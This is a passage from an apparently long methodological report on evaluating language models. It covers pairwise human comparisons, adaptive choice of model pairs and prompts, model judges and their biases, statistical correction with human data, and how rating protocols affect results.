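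This works only as well as the Bradley–Terry model fits. The much larger figure of 32,895 comes from testing each pair on its own votes, without assuming that the results of other pairs can be used to predict its result. That assumption sometimes fails. *UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found 81 groups of three models whose results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) in more than 1.7 million comparisons from Arena. Some of these cycles may be due to chance, since a pair needed only 50 comparisons to be counted.

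Son, Oh and colleagues also conclude in *Arena-lite* that comparing models through a baseline is less reliable than comparing them directly, and they propose a knockout tournament instead. A knockout among ten models takes nine matches per prompt, as many as comparing nine models with a baseline, but every match is between two models the evaluator wants to rank.

Comparing every model with a baseline still makes sense when the baseline is the model the evaluator cares about. A company deciding whether to replace its current model needs only the nine comparisons with that model. A baseline is also convenient when new models keep arriving, because an eleventh model needs 731 judgements against the baseline but 7,310 to test it separately against all ten others. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the baseline design did far worse than random pairing on a fixed set of models, but did well when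 models kept arriving.

### Choosing which models to compare

Most pairs need fewer than 731 judgements, so using that many on every pair is wasteful. Suppose the ten models are evenly spaced and each beats the next one down 56% of the time. Models two places apart then have a margin of 0.118 and need 188 judgements, while the best and worst models need 17. If each pair gets only as many as it needs, all 45 pairs take about 9,400 judgements, including 6,579 for the nine neighbouring pairs.

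Confirming only that the top model beats the other nine takes even fewer judgements, about 1,180, or just under 100 hours. This figure depends on the spacing between the models, which nobody knows in advance. The sequential test described earlier avoids this problem by stopping early on easy pairs.

An evaluator can also leave some pairs unjudged by treating the ranking as a sorting problem. Merge sort, a standard algorithm, splits a list in two, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining item from each. It needs at most 25 pairs to rank ten models, and at most 237 of the 1,225 possible pairs to rank fifty. At 731 judgements per pair, 25 pairs require 18,275 judgements, or about 1,520 hours.

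Sorting saves less if the evaluator already stops early on easy pairs. It has to compare every pair of neighbours in the ranking, because no other result settles their order, and these pairs need the most judgements. In the evenly spaced example, skipping all non-neighbouring pairs would save at most 30%.

Sorting also assumes that judgements are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, designed a method called PAIRS for cases where this is doubtful. They built it to rank texts using a model judge, so it has not been shown to work for ranking models with human raters. When the judge is confident, PAIRS merges the lists in the usual way. When the judge is unsure, PAIRS continues with both possible orders and finally chooses the one that best fits the judge's stated probabilities.

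The extra search helps when the judge is inconsistent. With GPT-3.5-turbo judging the coherence of summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.36 for plain merge sort to 0.42. With GPT-4-turbo, it was 0.53 for both methods, which Liu and colleagues attribute to that model's more transitive judgements. More searching takes more comparisons, from roughly N log N for N texts towards N². Human raters don't give a probability with each verdict, so an evaluator would have to estimate it from many judgements of the same pair.

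For large collections, PAIRS sorts a sample first and then places each remaining text by binary search. It compares the text with the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and keeps halving until it finds the text's position. The same method would place an eleventh model among ten ranked models with at most four comparisons, or 2,924 judgements at 731 per comparison.

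Another approach assigns each new judgement to the pair whose win rate is least certain, instead of sorting. Yuan and colleagues tested one such rule, which they attribute to Arena, using language models as judges. It did better than random pairing with GPT-4o as the judge, but not with GPT-3.5-turbo.

Their own method, UniCBE, considers uncertainty along with two other aims. Before each judgement, it gives every combination of two models and a prompt three weights, held in three matrices:

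- The accuracy matrix favours combinations that the study has used least. By default, the weight halves each time the two models have met, and again each time either of them has answered that prompt.
- The convergence matrix favours pairs of models whose win rate is still uncertain. Its weight is the standard error of the win rate.
- The scalability matrix favours models with few comparisons so far, which sends judgements to newcomers.

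UniCBE multiplies the three weights and picks the combination with the highest product. In simulations with 15 models, 805 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, it matched the accuracy of random sampling with over 17% fewer judgements. When a new model joined after every 2,000 judgements, it needed over 50% fewer. Removing the accuracy matrix hurt the results most, so uniform coverage seems to matter more here than targeting uncertainty. UniCBE also did better than the alternatives on human judgements, but that test included only six models and the results fluctuated more.

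Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank models by combining a sorting algorithm with their sequential test. The algorithm picks a pair of models, the test collects judgements until one model is far enough ahead, and the result determines which pair comes next. On recorded Arena votes for 46 models, the method used 9.7% of the available judgements. On two other collections, with 17 and 19 models, it used 6.8% and 21.8%.

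The resulting rankings were slightly worse than those from all the data. On the Arena votes, the ranking agreed with raters' preferences 61.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for Bradley–Terry scores fitted to every vote and 50% for a random order. Even picking the more popular model in each pair separately would give only 63.7%, because raters disagree so much.

These much larger savings are not directly comparable with UniCBE's 17%, which is measured against random sampling at equal accuracy. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure theirs against using every judgement in the collection, including any that a sensible evaluator would have skipped.

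They save judgements partly by tolerating more mistakes on pairs that take many judgements to settle. The sorting method used 15.0% of the Arena judgements when the risk of error was the same for every pair, and 9.7% when it could vary the risk. A mistake between two nearly equal models does little harm to the overall ranking, so this trade is reasonable for someone who wants a rough order of 46 models, but bad for someone who wants to know which of the top two is better.

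Other adaptive designs also choose pairs by how informative they are likely to be. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* selects them by variance to avoid redundant comparisons. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) looks for a single best model. It favours models with similar scores and gives a bonus to those with few comparisons. It also considers the price of answers. If spending exceeds the target, expensive models receive a larger penalty and appear less often. This could matter when answers cost more than raters' time, but it also leaves less evidence about the expensive models.

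### Choosing which prompts to use

When the result for a pair of models is uncertain, another judgement is often worth collecting, because more votes will show which model is ahead. But that judgement is poorly used on a prompt where raters split evenly, because the next verdict there is equally likely to favour either model, whichever is better overall.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by comparing random sampling with other ways of picking prompts. Picking the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes needed fewer judgements than random sampling in only 12% of trials on the Arena data, and in 17% and 38% on the other two collections. Picking prompts on which the two models' answers differed most in wording also did worse than random sampling, beating it in 41% to 44% of trials.

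Their own method has a language model read the prompts and the results so far, and predict which model raters will prefer on each prompt. The method then favours prompts likely to produce clear evidence for one side, with more weight on the side currently ahead. It was quicker than random sampling in 57% to 59% of trials. On the Arena data the figure was 57.3% with a standard error of about 7 points, so the advantage there could be due to chance. The percentages show only how often the method was quicker, so the savings could still be very small.

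Favouring some prompts distorts the win rate unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose a study covers two equally common prompts, and model A wins 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other. The true win rate is 75%, but if the evaluator uses the first prompt for 80% of judgements, the raw win rate is 84%. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each judgement by the prompt's intended share divided by its actual share. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which bring the average back to 75%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues build this correction into their test, so poor predictions can waste judgements but don't raise the risk of naming the wrong winner.

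Lee asks whether dividing judgements differently among prompt types can make up for having too few of them. That depends on how the margin between the models varies by type. For each type, the evidence grows with the number of judgements times the square of the margin, so if the margin is the same on every type, the total evidence is the same however the evaluator divides the budget.

Lee's proof that no division does much better than a proportional one covers the worst case, in which the evaluator doesn't know which prompts the models differ on, and the difference may be in those sampled least. The proof also covers divisions that adapt as results come in. Suppose 60% of prompts are general chat, 30% are writing and 10% are code. A proportional split of 1,000 judgements gives them 600, 300 and 100. If the evaluator moves 300 judgements from chat to code and the models turn out to differ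 only on chat, the study has half as much evidence of the difference.

A second theorem describes when adapting does help. If a few prompt types account for most of the difference, the evaluator can proceed in two stages. In the screening stage, the evaluator collects a small, equal number of judgements on each type. The evaluator then keeps the 10% to 30% of types with the largest margins in either direction and spends the rest of the budget on those.

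For example, if there are ten equally common types, with a margin of 0.20 on two of them and no difference on the other eight, the overall margin is 0.04. Detecting it with a proportional split takes about 1,640 judgements. Under Lee's rule, the screening stage uses about 24 judgements per type, or 240 in all. If screening finds the right two types, another 66 judgements are enough, for a total of 306. If it finds one right type and one wrong one, the margin among those two is 0.10 and the total rises to about 500, still less than a third of the original 1,640. In Lee's simulations, there were also gains when screening picked out the best types only imperfectly.

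If all ten types had a margin of 0.04 instead, the 240 screening judgements would be wasted, because the remaining types would be no easier than the ones the evaluator dropped and would still need about 1,640 judgements.

Two-stage screening helped little when Lee replayed both strategies on existing human judgements. On Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, it did not raise average power and sometimes lowered it. On MT-Bench, mean power across 15 pairs of models rose from 0.067 to 0.081. Most pairs showed no improvement, and the largest gain was 0.175. Both MT-Bench averages are close to 0.05, the rate at which the test would report a difference when none existed, so these studies were too small to be useful under either strategy.

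Screening also changes what the evaluator can conclude. The final test uses only judgements on the types kept after screening, and it doesn't reweight them to match the original mix. A model that wins on those two types could still lose overall if it is slightly worse on the other eight.

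## Combining model judges with human judgements

Choosing pairs and prompts well reduces the number of judgements a study needs, but a person still has to read both answers for each one. A model judge can do that reading for a few cents. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed model judges because human preferences are slow and expensive to collect. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports paying about $4,000 for 100,000 verdicts from GPT-4, or four cents each. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes one test in which a frontier model found every item in the top group of a ranking for about 42 cents in total.

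A model judge is also easier to reuse later than a panel of experts. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark in which experts grade models' executive decisions, notes that once the organisers lose access to their experts, they can't add newer models without repeating the whole study.

### Experts and an automated grader on GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much expert time a model judge could save. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and a human professional, though Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

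Each model produced three answers to each task, and three experts graded each answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Grading would cost about $250,000 per model, at one hour per comparison and the $125 an hour used earlier.

OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between the experts themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. They define agreement as one minus the difference between two scores, so it counts as half an agreement when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a side.

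Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. The experts scored 20.8 points above that and the grader 15.7, so the gap of five points is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

The 65.7% also leaves out tasks that the grader couldn't handle. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220, for four kinds of reason:

- The grader had no internet access, so it could not check tasks that required it.
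- It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks.
- Some documents displayed differently because it lacked their fonts.
- It had trouble with sounds other than speech.

Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

Some evaluators of professional work still relied on human judgement in the second half of 2026. EuroExec used experts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work.

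### What model judges get wrong

A model judge may change its verdict when the two items it is comparing swap places. *FrontierFinance* (2026) used three model judges to compare benchmark questions with each other, then repeated 20,000 comparisons in the opposite order. The judges' combined verdict changed in 7% of these comparisons overall, in 2% of those the judges had called very clear, and in 28% of those they had called close. Position bias therefore matters most for close comparisons, which already need the most judgements.

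Running every comparison in both orders deals with part of this problem. An evaluator could then call a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict, but *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that debiasing may turn moderate differences in quality into ties and hide real improvements. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders keeps more information. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 65%, which still favours A. Such uncertainty is common; for one judge in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the probability was between 20% and 80% on 43% of pairs.

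Length is harder to correct for. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites earlier studies in which judges preferred longer answers, and answers with lists, regardless of quality. As with the lawyers in the previous section, some of that preference may be justified, and a judge's verdicts alone can't show how much. An evaluator who removes the whole effect of length may also remove part of a real difference in quality.

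Model judges may also favour their own work. In Epoch AI's tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. GDPval offers weaker evidence, as its GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when it assessed the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to self-preference. Experts also agreed less with each other about capable models, because their work was harder to tell from a professional's. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on other companies' models, so the difficulty of judging capable models probably doesn't fully explain the grader's lower agreement.

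Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested judges on pairs where the better option doesn't depend on taste. They took 1,858 experiment proposals based on published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version with 77.9% accuracy. The models were highly sensitive to the order of the two proposals, and they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Some of the apparent errors may be due to invalid items, because only an estimated 86% of the items were valid, based on a human check.

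### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

If a judge's mistakes were spread evenly, they would shrink a model's measured lead without changing the ranking, but the mistakes can depend on the model under test. Similarly, if an exam is graded with an answer key written by a weaker student, a stronger student loses a mark for every question they get right and the key gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the best student gets the lowest mark if all the students are strictly better than the one who wrote the key and every question has two possible answers.

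They found a milder version of this with real models. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When they used its answers as the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models changed substantially.

If a judge matches human verdicts on a fraction a of pairwise comparisons, its win rate for a model can differ from the human win rate by up to 1 − a in either direction. At 85% agreement, if the judge gives model A a win rate of 60%, the human win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

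A judge can agree with people on most pairs even if its verdicts give no information about which answer a person would prefer on any particular pair. If people prefer A on 90% of pairs, a judge that ignores the answers and picks A at random 90% of the time will agree with them on 82% of pairs. Its win rate for A will also be correct on average.

Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), an open model from Meta matched expert annotators on 98.4% of verdicts about safety and 84.8% of verdicts about proactivity. It is hard to tell how much of either figure is due to chance without knowing how often the experts gave each verdict.

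### Correcting the judge with human judgements

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human judgements to correct a large number of model verdicts. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often people prefer A to B. People judge 200 pairs of answers, and the model judge gives a verdict on the same 200 and on 10,000 other pairs from the same mix of prompts.

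1. The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts on the 10,000 pairs. Say the judge picks A in 60% of them.
2. On the 200 shared pairs, the evaluator subtracts the judge's win rate for A from the human one. If people pick A in 54% and the judge picks A in 61%, the difference is −7 percentage points.
3. The evaluator adds the difference to the judge's average: 60% − 7 points = 53%.

The judge's 60% on its own would have a 95% interval of about ±1 point, but the estimate would be biased. Collecting more verdicts from the judge would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

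The corrected estimate is right on average, whatever the judge's biases. Its precision depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree on the shared pairs, because frequent disagreement makes the correction uncertain. A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the 200 human judgements alone.

A weight, λ, fixes this. The final estimate is λ times the corrected estimate plus (1 − λ) times the plain human average. With n shared pairs and N others, the best weight is:

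λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

The covariance is large when the judge tends to pick A on the same pairs as people. In the example, the best weight is 0.70 if the judge agrees with people on 85% of the shared pairs, and 0.31 if it agrees on 66%. The table shows the standard error of A's win rate, in percentage points.

| Agreement | Humans alone | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best weight |
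|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 66% | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

With the best weight and unlimited judge verdicts, n human judgements give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) human judgements would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with two-way verdicts if it treats the judge as a black box and people judge a random sample of pairs.

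If people and the judge each pick A half the time, the correlation between their verdicts is ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which they agree. With A coded as 1 and B as 0, each verdict has a variance of 0.25. They both pick A on a/2 of the pairs, so the covariance is a/2 − 0.25, and dividing by 0.25 gives 2a − 1.

The next table applies this to the earlier example, a margin of 0.06, which takes 731 decisive human judgements to detect without a model judge.

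| Agreement a | Correlation ρ | Value of each human judgement | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.04 | 702 |
| 66% | 0.32 | 1.11 | 656 |
| 71% | 0.42 | 1.21 | 602 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.56 | 468 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1.96 | 373 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.78 | 263 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.26 | 139 |

A model judge that agrees with people 66% of the time, roughly GDPval's figure, saves only about a tenth of the human work. The estimate is rough for GDPval because its agreement measure gives half credit for ties. Even a judge that agreed with experts as often as they agree with each other, 71% of the time, would save less than a fifth.

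Disagreement among people also limits how much a model judge can help. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of experts prefer A on each pair couldn't predict the verdict of the particular expert asked. With evenly split verdicts, ρ² can't be higher than the correlation between two experts. If experts agree 71% of the time, that correlation is 0.42, so no judge can make one expert judgement as informative as more than about 1.7 expert judgements alone.

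Having the model judge compare ten extra pairs for each human judgement gives 91% of the reduction in variance that unlimited verdicts would give. But each extra pair needs two answers from the models under test, which can cost more than the judge. At 66% agreement, this ratio reduces the number of human judgements needed from 731 to 663. The judge then needs 6,630 extra pairs, or 13,260 answers. These answers cost $133 at one cent each and $66,300 at $5 each, as in the earlier example of long tasks. The 68 expert judgements saved would have cost $8,500, at one hour each and $125 an hour.

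Some model judges add much more to human judgements than others. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested two judges on comparisons between Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first judge agreed with people 69% of the time when they preferred one model and 74% when they preferred the other. The second judge's rates were 67% and 47%. If the two models were evenly matched, using the first judge would help as much as collecting about 23% more human judgements, and using the second as much as collecting about 2% more.

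The same study compared ways of correcting the judge. The older Rogan–Gladen method estimates the judge's two error rates and uses them to correct its overall win rate, which involves dividing by the sum of the two agreement rates minus one. For the second judge that is 0.67 + 0.47 − 1 = 0.14, so any sampling error in the judge's win rate becomes about seven times as large. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference gave intervals about three times narrower, and they contained the true value about as often as they should. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and allows them to differ between parts of the data.

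### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for models that are better than their judge. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time, but no more than the tested model's score, ρ² is at most one half. Adding judge verdicts, however many, can then at most double the effective sample size of the human data.

For example, suppose a model wins 90 of 100 comparisons according to people, and the judge agrees with them on 90. At best, the judge identifies all 10 losses and its 10 mistakes are all wins reported as losses, so half of the losses it reports are false. Each human judgement is then worth 1.8 times as much as it would be without the judge. If the judge instead misses 5 real losses and reports 5 false ones, the figure is 1.25.

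The theorem applies most naturally when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. On a question with two possible answers, the judge's agreement rate is its accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it tests. In a pairwise comparison, the model's score is its win rate. A model that wins 56% of the time against a close rival meets the condition only if the judge agrees with people on at most 56% of pairs. For most close pairs, the theorem therefore sets no limit. A judge with 90% agreement would nearly triple the value of the human data, but such a judge is hard to find.

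In practice, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw gains above two. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the best possible gain was below two for every model, though close to it for some. On MMLU it was often much smaller, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7b. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, raising it slightly above two for one more model.

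The limit is looser if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could in principle make human data as useful as up to four times as much human data alone. The theorem also applies to other cheap sources of verdicts. An evaluator who replaces lawyers with crowd workers faces the same limit if the workers are less accurate than the tested model.

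Later results are consistent with modest gains. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, tried adding automated verdicts to 200 human-annotated samples. The judge too often reported success where people saw failure, and even large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest amount of human annotation. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a better judge might have helped more.

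### When judges fall well short of experts

More capable models do not always make better judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. At 60% agreement, adding a model judge to human data helps only about as much as collecting 4% more human judgements.

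The 77% applies to pairs on which experts were unusually likely to agree. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. Before the discussions, they agreed on 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They then estimated human agreement by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion. A more usual method, which requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

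The models made some errors because they gave too much weight to the question in the prompt. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, but raters were instructed not to focus on how well the proposals answered it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, that implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

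Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on TASTE. Each model's score is based on only 92 pairs and is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the results are weak evidence of which model is the better judge.

A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither side had enough time to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little and had no web search. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning, so the objection may be partly right.

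Model judges can do better on similar material. *LigBench* (2026) reports strong consistency between a model judge and PhD-level researchers on 100 randomly chosen pairs of research ideas. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge on the specific task it will judge.

### Deciding whether to use a judge

An evaluator can settle the question with a small validation study before paying for the full comparison.

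1. **Fix the judge.** Choose the model version and instructions in advance, and run every pair in both orders. If possible, avoid a judge from the same developer as either model under test.
2. **Collect human judgements on a random sample.** About 200 pairs from the planned comparison is a reasonable start, with a second person judging at least half of them. Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 responses with the model's identity and all automated labels hidden. That sample contained equal numbers of responses that the judge had called safe and unsafe. Anyone who samples this way has to reweight the results before using the agreement rate.
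3. **Compare the judge with people.** Calculate ρ directly if either model wins much more than half the time, because the shortcut 2a − 1 no longer holds. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends reporting agreement between humans alongside the judge's results, and breaking both down into groups, since a single overall figure can hide large differences. If people barely agree with each other, a judge won't help much.
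4. **Check whether the judge is enough alone.** It can identify the winner without a correction if its win rate is further from 50% than its disagreement rate with people. At 85% agreement, that means a win rate above 65% or below 35%, with some allowance for sampling error in both figures.
5. **Otherwise, calculate how many human judgements to keep.** If n₀ is the number needed without a judge, and the judge sees ten extra pairs for each human judgement, the study needs about n₀(1 − ρ²/1.1).
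6. **Compare the costs.** Include the judge's verdicts and the extra answers. If the saving in human time is smaller, leave the judge out.

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 80% of the 200 pairs, and the evaluator wants to detect a margin of 0.06. The 95% interval for agreement runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If the evaluator uses the lower end to be safe, ρ is 0.49 and the study needs about 571 decisive human judgements instead of 731. The validation sample supplies up to 200 of them, if the judge's instructions haven't changed since it was collected.

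Whether saving 160 human judgements is worthwhile depends on how much the raters are paid. The model judge needs about 5,710 extra pairs, which cost roughly $570 at one cent per answer and four cents per verdict, with each pair judged in both orders. Lawyers who charge $125 an hour and take five minutes per judgement would cost about $1,670 for the 160 judgements, so the judge saves money. Crowd workers at $15 an hour, working at the same pace, would cost $200, so the judge would save money only if each verdict cost less than about three-quarters of a cent.

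When evaluators add a new model to the comparison, they need a new sample of human judgements for it, because a model judge that was unbiased on the earlier models may be biased for or against the new one.

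## What raters are asked, and the lack of a common protocol

Evaluators test model judges against human verdicts, which depend on how the comparison is set up. Two careful teams can compare the same two models and report different win rates if one takes its prompts from real users and allows ties, while the other writes its own prompts and makes raters pick a winner.

Few protocol choices have had their effects measured, partly because measuring one takes so many judgements. An evaluator has to run the comparison under both versions of the protocol. If two models are evenly matched, detecting a 5-point change in the win rate takes about 2,100 decisive judgements under each version, or 4,200 in all. That is four times as many as a single study needs to detect a 55% win rate.

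### Prompts, model settings and turns

Prompts can come from users, from the evaluator or from professionals in a field. Users' prompts show what people want from a model, but almost every one is different, so several raters rarely judge the same pair of answers. If the evaluator writes a set of prompts, every model gets the same tasks and others can repeat the study, but the tasks reflect one team's idea of what matters. Tasks from professionals are useful to a buyer who needs a model for that kind of work, but they cost the most to write and judge.

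The choice of prompts can change the result a great deal, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat on game programming and film recommendations showed. It may also affect how often raters reject both answers. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, voters chose "both are bad" 11.1% of the time on prompts the site had flagged as frequently repeated, and 17.7% of the time on the rest. The two groups may have involved different mixes of models, which could explain part of the gap.

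A model's answers can also vary with its settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions it receives before the user's message) and reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering). Default settings show what most users get, but a company choosing a model for its own product should test with the settings it will run. Giving every model the same settings may not make the comparison fair, because "high" effort on one model may involve far more computation than on another. An alternative is to match the cost per answer.

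These settings can matter a great deal. More reasoning raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy as a judge of research proposals by 12 percentage points. Judging proposals is a different task from writing answers for raters, but the change is large compared with the gaps between leading models. A system prompt that asks for short answers could also lose a model votes, because length strongly affected the lawyers' verdicts in JudgmentBench.

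Changes in settings are hard to spot afterwards. Chen and colleagues point out that a company can change a model's system prompt, level of randomness or limit on answer length without changing the model version. Arena's log doesn't record these settings, so the researchers had to look for sudden or gradual changes in how much each model wrote.

An evaluator also has to decide how long each conversation should be. With a single turn, both models respond to the same text, and the rater has less to read. Longer conversations show whether a model remembers what the user said and can correct its mistakes. But the user's second message follows two different first answers, and it may suit one better.

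About 86% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' main sample followed a single turn. "Both are bad" made up 17.2% of those votes, and the reported figures imply roughly 16% or 17% for longer conversations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, because Arena's users decide when to continue.

### Hiding names and varying the order

Showing raters the models' names makes sense only if the evaluator wants to predict what customers will choose when they can see who made each product. Hiding the names matters most when raters have a stake in the result, such as researchers judging their own system against a competitor's. Hiding them can fail if the answers reveal the model, as happened in GDPval when Grok's name appeared in its answers.

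Position bias can create a sizeable lead on its own. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters pick the answer on the left 55% of the time. If model A is always on the left, it wins 55% of comparisons and appears to lead by 35 points on the score scale. If each model is on the left half the time, both win 50%. Tossing a coin to decide the order of each pair leaves a small imbalance. In a study of 100 judgements, model A will typically be on the left in 45 to 55 of them, which moves its win rate by up to half a percentage point. Assigning exactly half the pairs to each order removes this imbalance.

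The page layout seems to matter less, at least on Arena. Its developers changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period Chen and colleagues studied, and eleven of those changes were major. The share of "both are bad" votes shifted by an average of 1.6 percentage points, up or down, at the major changes, but it shifted by the same amount at arbitrarily chosen dates.

### Overall preference or named criteria

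Asking raters simply which answer is better, as Arena does, is quick and lets them weigh accuracy, style and usefulness as they would in ordinary use. But one rater may vote for the more accurate answer and another for the friendlier one, and the win rate doesn't show which quality they voted for.

Asking about accuracy and style separately gives a more useful diagnosis but takes more time per pair. It may also reduce errors caused by fluent writing. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu et al., 2024) argues from research on cognitive biases that people confuse fluent writing with truth. If so, raters who are asked only about overall quality will sometimes reward a well-written mistake.

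*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this choice. It collects attempts to repeat published human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP). In one original study, raters judged which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to a given sentence. Two laboratories repeated it, and both ranked all four systems in the original order. In another, raters judged which of two summaries was better overall. One laboratory confirmed the original winner and the other found the opposite.

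The narrower question may have helped, but the two studies also differed in other ways. The paraphrase study had 120 raters in each repeat, while the summary study had only four. The systems in the paraphrase study were also far apart, whereas in the summary repeat that reversed the result, the two systems' average ranks were 1.46 and 1.49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A named criterion can still be hard to judge. In a third study, raters checked scientific definitions for factual errors and could use the internet. The original raters agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems contained an error. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The original and the repeat each had only two raters, so one person's strictness could have had a large effect.

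### Ties and rejected answers

Offering a tie lets raters report that they see no difference, but it changes the published win rate. Suppose that, of 100 raters comparing models A and B, 40 clearly prefer A, 20 clearly prefer B, and 40 are undecided.

| Answer options | For A | For B | Ties | A's win rate | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie offered, undecided raters use it | 40 | 20 | 40 | 66.7% | 120 |
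| No tie, undecided raters split evenly | 60 | 40 | – | 60.0% | 70 |
| No tie, undecided raters favour A three to one | 70 | 30 | – | 70.0% | 147 |

The raters with clear preferences are the same in every row, yet A's lead ranges from 70 to 147 points.

The options also affect how many judgements the study needs. Detecting A's lead with 90% power takes about 158 judgements, including ties, when raters can call a tie. Without a tie button, it takes 263 if undecided raters guess, and 66 if they favour A three to one. Making people choose therefore reduces the number needed only if undecided raters have a real leaning, which in this example means at least 57% of them leaning towards A.

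Groups of raters also differ in how readily they prefer one response over another. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser tried to repeat an evaluation of how fluent several systems' text was, but could not reproduce the original results. Their raters were more inclined than the original raters to prefer one of the responses.

A "both are bad" option lets raters distinguish two equally useless answers from two equally good ones, which a tie option alone doesn't. But like a tie, a "both are bad" vote doesn't pick a winner. Of Arena's votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", which left 64.3% decisive. At that rate, collecting the 731 decisive judgements needed to detect a margin of 0.06 would take about 1,137 votes.

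Chen and colleagues suggest asking two questions instead. The rater must choose A or B, then say whether the answers are acceptable. Every comparison then counts towards the ranking, and the evaluator still learns when the better answer wasn't good enough. The second question takes extra time, so it is probably worth asking only if somebody will use the responses to it.

### Who judges, and whose verdicts count

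The right raters are the people whose preferences the study is about, unless the task requires knowledge they lack. A company that sells a tutoring app should ask students which explanation they find clearer, and teachers which one is correct. The choice of raters affects the win rate. When experts rejudged Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, they favoured GPT-4-Turbo more often than ordinary voters had.

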